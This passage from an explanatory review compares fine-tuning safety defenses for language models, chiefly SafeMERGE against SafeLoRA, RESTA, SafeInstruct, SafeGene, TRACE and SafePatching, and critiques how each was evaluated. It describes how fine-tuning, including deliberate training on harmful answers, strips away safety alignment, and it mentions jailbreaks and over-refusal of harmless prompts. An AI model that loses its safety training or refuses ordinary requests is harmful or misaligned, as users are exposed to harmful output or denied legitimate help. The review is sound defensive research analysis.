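By that standard, only Qwen-2 is clearly safer on DirectHarm after the repair than it was originally. The gains for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 are roughly within the margin, as is Llama-2's small loss. Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 also beat their originals on every telecom task, but each model's comparisons all use the same figure for its original, so they are not independent confirmations.

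The paper gives no error bars. Some of its rates, such as 8.1% and 10.1%, are also impossible if each of the 400 prompts had one graded answer, because every rate would then be a multiple of 0.25%. The researchers may have averaged several runs, which would make the rates more precise than estimated here, or some answers may be missing from the count.

A larger concern is that the team chose τ, α and the safe adapters using the same prompts as for the final results. If ten combinations of settings all had a true harmfulness rate of 9%, the lowest of ten independent measurements would, by chance, be about 2 points too low on average. That is far too little to explain the main result, but enough to matter for the comparisons with the original models.

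Djuhera and colleagues defend tuning on the test data by saying that DirectHarm and HexPhi have no separate validation sets, and that all the relevant earlier work, including the methods they compare against, does the same. They ran one check, on Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on GSM8K, using 20% of the data to choose the settings and the other 80% to test them. The best threshold was again about 0.7, and they describe the results as statistically consistent with the main ones but give no figures. They conclude that the settings depend on the model's structure and not on the particular data, but one model and one task are limited evidence for that. They also don't say whether they chose the safe adapter again for this check.

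The telecom results can't settle the matter either. The longer SafeMERGE paper describes the telecom thresholds as the ones already found to be best, but *SafeCOMM*, which has nearly identical results, reports a search for the best trade-off between safety and task score.

The choice of judge seems to matter less. For the eight repaired models, ShieldGemma-9B gave DirectHarm rates between 0.3 and 0.6 points lower than Llama Guard's. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one classifier, although two classifiers of similar size may miss the same harmful answers.

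Measured safety can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. After medical fine-tuning, one Llama-3.1 checkpoint tested by Seth and colleagues refused 79.5% of requests in HarmBench but only 22.1% in AdvBench, both standard prompt sets. It is reassuring that SafeMERGE improves safety on DirectHarm, HexPhi and TeleHarm, but all three consist of direct requests.

The team used IFEval, a test of following instructions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check that the repair leaves general abilities intact. Llama-2 scored 23.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options, so the exam cannot be used to tell whether this model kept any of its knowledge.

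### What the experiments leave out

None of the tests measures over-refusal, which is when a model refuses a harmless question because it sounds alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. The safe adapter's training doesn't teach it to answer such questions. High scores on GSM8K and PubMedQA show that the repaired models don't refuse everything, but arithmetic problems and questions about biomedical abstracts rarely resemble dangerous requests. Seth and colleagues test for over-refusal separately, using the harmless but alarming prompts in OR-Bench's Hard-1k subset.

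The researchers also did not test jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request, for example as a story or role-play. A model that refuses every blunt request in DirectHarm can still comply with a disguised one.

Djuhera and colleagues also did not test SafeMERGE on a model that someone had deliberately trained to be harmful. They had such models, because one of the rival defenses requires them. After training on a dataset called HarmfulQA, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 94% of DirectHarm requests. They used these models only to build that defense and report no attempt to repair one. The results on harmless data don't show that SafeMERGE could do so, since the similarity score can't detect an update that directly reverses alignment.

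## How does it compare with SafeLoRA, SafePatching and other defenses?

Djuhera and colleagues compared SafeMERGE with four defenses that also need no custom training algorithm. SafeLoRA, RESTA and RESTA-Instruct edit the weights of a finished model, while SafeInstruct changes the training data. They did not include SafePatching, which also merges weight changes but serves a different purpose.

### What each defense changes

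SafeLoRA selects layers with the same score as SafeMERGE, but replaces each low-scoring update Δ*W*_f with *C*Δ*W*_f. The user needs the base and aligned models, but no safety examples or further training. The repaired adapter stays at rank 8 because *C* multiplies only the thin matrix *A*.

Multiplying by *C* changes an update's size as well as its direction, scaling it by σᵢ²/‖*V*‖ along each output direction. For a square matrix, the average of these multipliers equals the root-mean-square entry of *V*, which is roughly how much alignment changed each weight. Weights in these models are mostly a few hundredths, and alignment usually changes them by far less. If the typical change in a 4096 × 4096 matrix is 0.001, the average multiplier is also 0.001. A direction would then need about 100 times the average share of ‖*V*‖² to keep even a tenth of the update along it.

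If that estimate is roughly right, SafeLoRA nearly deletes the updates it repairs, which leaves the weights in those layers close to the aligned model's. It can remove damage, but it adds no new safety training.

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, proposed something simpler: averaging the fine-tuned model with the aligned model it came from. If the fine-tuned model gets a weight of λ, then

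*W*_merged = (1 − λ)*W*_aligned + λ(*W*_aligned + Δ*W*_f) = *W*_aligned + λΔ*W*_f

So the merge shrinks every task update by the same factor, as SafeMERGE would if it merged every layer with a safe adapter whose updates were all zero. Djuhera's team call their version of this method RESTA-Instruct.

RESTA itself, which Rishabh Bhardwaj and colleagues introduced in 2024, starts by making a model worse. The user fine-tunes the aligned model on harmful answers, which gives a harmful adapter Δ*W*_h, and then subtracts a share *s* of it from the task adapter:

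Δ*W*_RESTA = Δ*W*_f − *s*Δ*W*_h

The idea is that if adding Δ*W*_h removes safety, subtracting it should restore safety. Some versions first apply DARE, the random-deletion method, to the harmful adapter.

SafeInstruct adds harmful prompts paired with safe answers to the task data before fine-tuning. It doesn't need a base model or a second adapter, but someone whose fine-tuned checkpoint has already become less safe would have to retrain from the aligned model.

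The experiments don't include two related methods, SOMF and LSSF. SOMF realigns a fine-tuned model by masking weight changes. *LSSF* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reverses a harmful update as RESTA does, but adds back only the part that lies in the aligned model's main directions when that model refuses harmful prompts.

### Results in the SafeMERGE experiments

These are averages over the same eight settings as before:

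| Defense | Extra data | DirectHarm (%) | HexPhi (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | none | 12.2 | 8.7 | 60.7 |
| None (fine-tuned model) | none | 23.2 | 14.3 | 70.3 |
| SafeMERGE | safe answers | 8.9 | 6.9 | 71.0 |
| SafeInstruct | safe answers | 12.0 | 8.2 | 70.3 |
| RESTA | harmful answers | 13.4 | 10.6 | 62.4 |
| RESTA-Instruct | none | 14.1 | 10.9 | 67.0 |
| SafeLoRA | none | 16.4 | 10.8 | 71.0 |

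SafeMERGE has the lowest harmfulness rates and, after rounding, ties for the highest task score. Djuhera and colleagues rank it ahead of SafeLoRA on task score, but SafeLoRA's unrounded average is slightly higher (71.02 versus 70.97).

Other defenses beat SafeMERGE on some measures in individual settings. RESTA was safer for Llama-2 on PubMedQA, with a DirectHarm rate of 5.8% against SafeMERGE's 8.1%. But its accuracy was 57.1%, compared with 72.2% for SafeMERGE and 55.2% before fine-tuning, so RESTA had removed nearly all of the gain from fine-tuning. On Qwen-2, SafeLoRA scored higher than SafeMERGE on both tasks, with 74.4% against 72.9% on GSM8K and 82.8% against 80.3% on PubMedQA. Both of SafeLoRA's scores were also higher than the undefended model's, perhaps because the fine-tuning had gone too far and SafeLoRA helped by removing some of it.

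SafeLoRA's DirectHarm rate stayed above the original model's in all eight settings. This is consistent with SafeLoRA resetting some layers and leaving the damage in the others.

On the three telecom datasets, SafeMERGE had the lowest DirectHarm rate of the five defenses for every model. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rate was 9.5% for SafeMERGE, 11.7% for SafeInstruct, 13.6% for both RESTA variants and 14.6% for SafeLoRA. SafeMERGE and SafeInstruct had almost the same average task score, 52.9% and 52.6%.

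### How fair is the comparison?

The largest difference in safety, 7.5 points, is between SafeMERGE and SafeLoRA. SafeMERGE uses an adapter trained on hundreds of safe answers, while SafeLoRA uses no safety data, so the gap reflects the extra data as well as the merging method.

SafeInstruct is a closer match because its safety examples come from the same public collection, but the amount of safety training still differs. In the main experiment, SafeInstruct's 2,500 safety examples were each used six times during training on GSM8K and twice on PubMedQA, where they made up only about 1.2% of a much larger training set. The safe adapters were trained on their examples ten times, with no task data in between.

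More safety examples generally made SafeInstruct safer, and the improvement had not clearly stopped at 2,500. For Qwen-2 on GSM8K, the DirectHarm rate fell from 19.5% with 100 examples to 15.7% with 1,000 and 13.7% with 2,500. A larger share of safety data might have narrowed the gap with SafeMERGE.

Llama-2 had a DirectHarm rate of 12.5% after ordinary fine-tuning on PubMedQA. When SafeInstruct mixed in 100 safety examples, the rate was 26.0%, and it took 2,500 examples to bring it back to 12.2%. A hundred safe answers are unlikely to have doubled the rate. Separate fine-tuning runs of the same model probably vary a lot. If so, a comparison based on one run can mislead. This mostly affects the comparison with SafeInstruct, because SafeMERGE, SafeLoRA and RESTA all repair the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

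Djuhera and colleagues reconstructed the two RESTA variants using AdvBench and HarmfulQA because RESTA's original harmful dataset was unavailable. They found that the DARE version was safer but hurt task performance, while the plain version kept task performance but left the models more harmful. RESTA's average task score of 62.4%, less than two points above the untuned models, suggests that the main results come from the safer end of this trade-off.

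For RESTA-Instruct, the printed formula adds half of the aligned model's weights to the full weights of the fine-tuned model. Following it literally would make nearly every weight about 1.5 times as large and probably ruin the model. The reported scores are far too good for that, so the team presumably used a proper average, but the exact procedure is unclear.

Farn and colleagues got better results from their own method. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use, and linear merging kept or slightly raised the task score every time. On the medical task, the share of harmful answers to HexPhi prompts fell from 38.9% to 4.1%. They chose the weight λ for each task with validation data, whereas Djuhera's team settled on 0.5. Results also depend on the model. In the SafeMERGE experiments, RESTA-Instruct lowered Llama-3.1's accuracy by only one or two points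 but reduced Qwen-2.5's GSM8K score from 77.0% to 65.7%.

Their results also weaken the argument that merging a fine-tuned model with the aligned model can't make it safer than the aligned model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 5.9% of HexPhi prompts before medical fine-tuning, 9.8% after it and 1.9% after the merge. It isn't clear why a merged model halfway between the two should be safer than either.

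In the published version of their paper, Farn and colleagues (2025) add that public safety data is usually worse than the data developers used for the original alignment. A method that reuses the original alignment avoids that problem. SafeMERGE depends on public data being good enough, and it apparently was for the four models in its experiments, at least on blunt requests.

### A test by another team

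Wang and colleagues included SafeMERGE and SafeLoRA in their tests of SafeGene, a reusable safety adapter. To build the adapter, they damage a copy of the aligned model with 320 harmful examples, then train the adapter to make the copy behave like the aligned model again. For each new task, they adjust only the adapter's strength in each selected layer, using 64 harmful and 64 ordinary examples. SafeGene leaves the task update at full strength, whereas SafeMERGE reduces it in every merged layer.

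The comparison also includes SaLoRA, which builds a fixed safety module and uses it during fine-tuning, so a user with an already fine-tuned model would have to repeat the training. Every method that needs safety data received the same 3,000 examples, while SafeLoRA used none.

The team fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on four language tasks, such as sorting news by topic, and measured how often they gave harmful answers to prompts from two test sets. They call this the attack success rate, but it measures the same kind of thing as the harmfulness rate:

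| Attack success rate (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.4 | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 47.5 | 54.8 |
| SafeLoRA | 40.6 | 52.2 |
| SafeMERGE | 37.8 | 42.0 |
| SaLoRA | 36.8 | 46.4 |
| SafeGene | 33.8 | 32.0 |

The paper reports an average of 41.2% for SaLoRA on the smaller model, but SaLoRA's results for the four tasks average 46.4%. This correction puts SaLoRA behind SafeMERGE instead of ahead of it. On each model, average task accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points among all the methods.

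Wang and colleagues also found SafeMERGE safer than SafeLoRA, on all four tasks and with both models, but it removed a smaller share of harmful answers than in Djuhera and colleagues' original experiments. On Qwen2.5-7B, it removed about a fifth of them, whereas in the original experiments it halved Qwen-2.5's DirectHarm rate. Wang and colleagues ran the rival methods with default settings instead of tuning them. They also trained larger adapters, at rank 16 and on every linear layer, and used different prompts and a different judge.

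SafeGene's lead deserves some caution because its developers ran the comparison, adjusting SafeGene to each task but leaving the other methods at their defaults. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. The main judge, Beaver-dam-7B, flagged about 43% of the fine-tuned 7B model's answers across three prompt sets. A second judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, was given a sample of 2,400 answers without the questions and flagged 80, or about 3%. The team reports no second-judge results for SafeMERGE, SafeLoRA or SaLoRA, so their ranking is based on Beaver-dam alone.

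### RESTA and SafeLoRA under harder conditions

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) considered the case of a company that fine-tunes models for many customers and can't know in advance which customers are malicious. They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, not just LoRA adapters, and some of their training data was deliberately harmful. They did not test SafeMERGE.

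The company has to choose one repair strength for all its customers, and a setting strong enough for a malicious customer's model would make an honest customer's model useless. Li's team tested RESTA at different strengths on a model trained on harmful examples and on one trained to summarize conversations. At the strongest setting, the harmful model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the summarizer's score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

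SafeLoRA had a similar problem when the team mixed harmful examples into the summarization data. It raised Llama's share of safe answers from 11% to 83% but lowered the summarization score from 47% to 8%. A drop that large is plausible if *C* nearly deletes the updates it multiplies. After training on 500 purely harmful examples, 8% of answers were safe with SafeLoRA, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Hsu and colleagues had restored Llama-2's safety almost completely after training on 100 harmful examples, but they used LoRA, a different model and less data.

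Zhou and colleagues also found that how much RESTA reduces accuracy varies widely. After LoRA fine-tuning to classify questions from Yahoo Answers, Llama-3.1's accuracy was 63% without a defense, 25% with RESTA and 64% with LSSF. For Qwen2.5 the figures were 68%, 63% and 68%. In the SafeMERGE experiments, RESTA lowered Qwen2.5's GSM8K score more, by 21 points compared with four for Llama-3.1. A user therefore can't predict the loss from the model alone.

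Li and colleagues' defense, TRACE, trains the safety update differently. They repeatedly damage a model a little further and train a single adapter to restore its refusals at each stage while preserving its performance on ordinary tasks. The provider adds this adapter to every customer's model at full strength, without selecting layers. In their tests, at least 94% of answers to harmful prompts were safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the undefended models. They leave for future work finer judgments about what a model should refuse, so over-refusal remains an open question for both TRACE and SafeMERGE.

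Replacing RESTA's reversed harmful update with TRACE's adapter raised the share of safe answers from 74.4% to 97.8% and the summarization score from 6.3% to 46.3% at the strongest setting. The merging rule stayed the same, so the improvement came from the update being merged. SafeMERGE's safe adapter is trained only on an intact aligned model, and training it on damaged models might improve SafeMERGE's results as well.

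### SafePatching

In *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024) start from an aligned model not fine-tuned for a task and try to make it resist jailbreaks better while refusing fewer harmless requests. These aims conflict because training a model to refuse more requests usually makes it refuse harmless ones too.

SafePatching trains two copies of the model on the same 500 harmful questions and answers. One copy learns to make the harmful answers less likely, and the other learns to give them. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights leaves two sets of weight changes, called patches. The first patch increases safety, while the second weakens refusal in general, including refusal of harmless requests.

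SafePatching keeps only 30% of each patch, because adding both in full would let them interfere with each other and with the model's other skills. It scores every weight by how much the loss on the harmful data would change if that weight were set to zero. From the safety patch it keeps the top 3% of weights, except those that are also in the top 2% for the other patch, and it fills the rest of the 30% at random. It then scales up the remaining changes to make up for the deleted ones and adds both patches to the model. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it multiplies the safety patch by 1 and the other patch by 0.2.

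With Llama-2, the average success rate of four jailbreak methods fell from 24.0% to 7.3% on questions used in training, and from 21.0% to 7.5% on new ones. General ability stayed the same. The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. On OKTest, a set of 300 harmless prompts with alarming words, refusals fell from 4.7% to 2.3%. On XSTest, which has 250 such prompts, they fell from 8.0% to either 3.3% or 7.6%, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. With 250 prompts, 3.3% is impossible, while 7.6% is 19 refusals, one fewer than before.

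The evidence is stronger on Gemma-1.1-7B, where XSTest refusals fell from 28.8% to 16.0% and OKTest refusals from 23.3% to 14.7%. Llama-3 and Mistral also refused fewer harmless prompts on both sets. But the comparison with other methods on Llama-3 is unreliable, because three of them have exactly the same results as on Llama-2 in every column.

Zhao and colleagues also tested RESTA on Llama-2. The resulting model refused 42% of the harmless prompts in one set and 66% in the other, and jailbreaks succeeded more often than on the original model. A defense can evidently do serious damage that researchers would miss if they measured only task scores and responses to harmful prompts.

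These results don't show whether SafePatching or SafeMERGE is better, because SafePatching improves an aligned model, SafeMERGE repairs a task-tuned one, and their developers used different prompts, attacks and judges. SafePatching's patches are weight differences, so a user could in principle add them to a task-tuned model, but Zhao's team did not try this.
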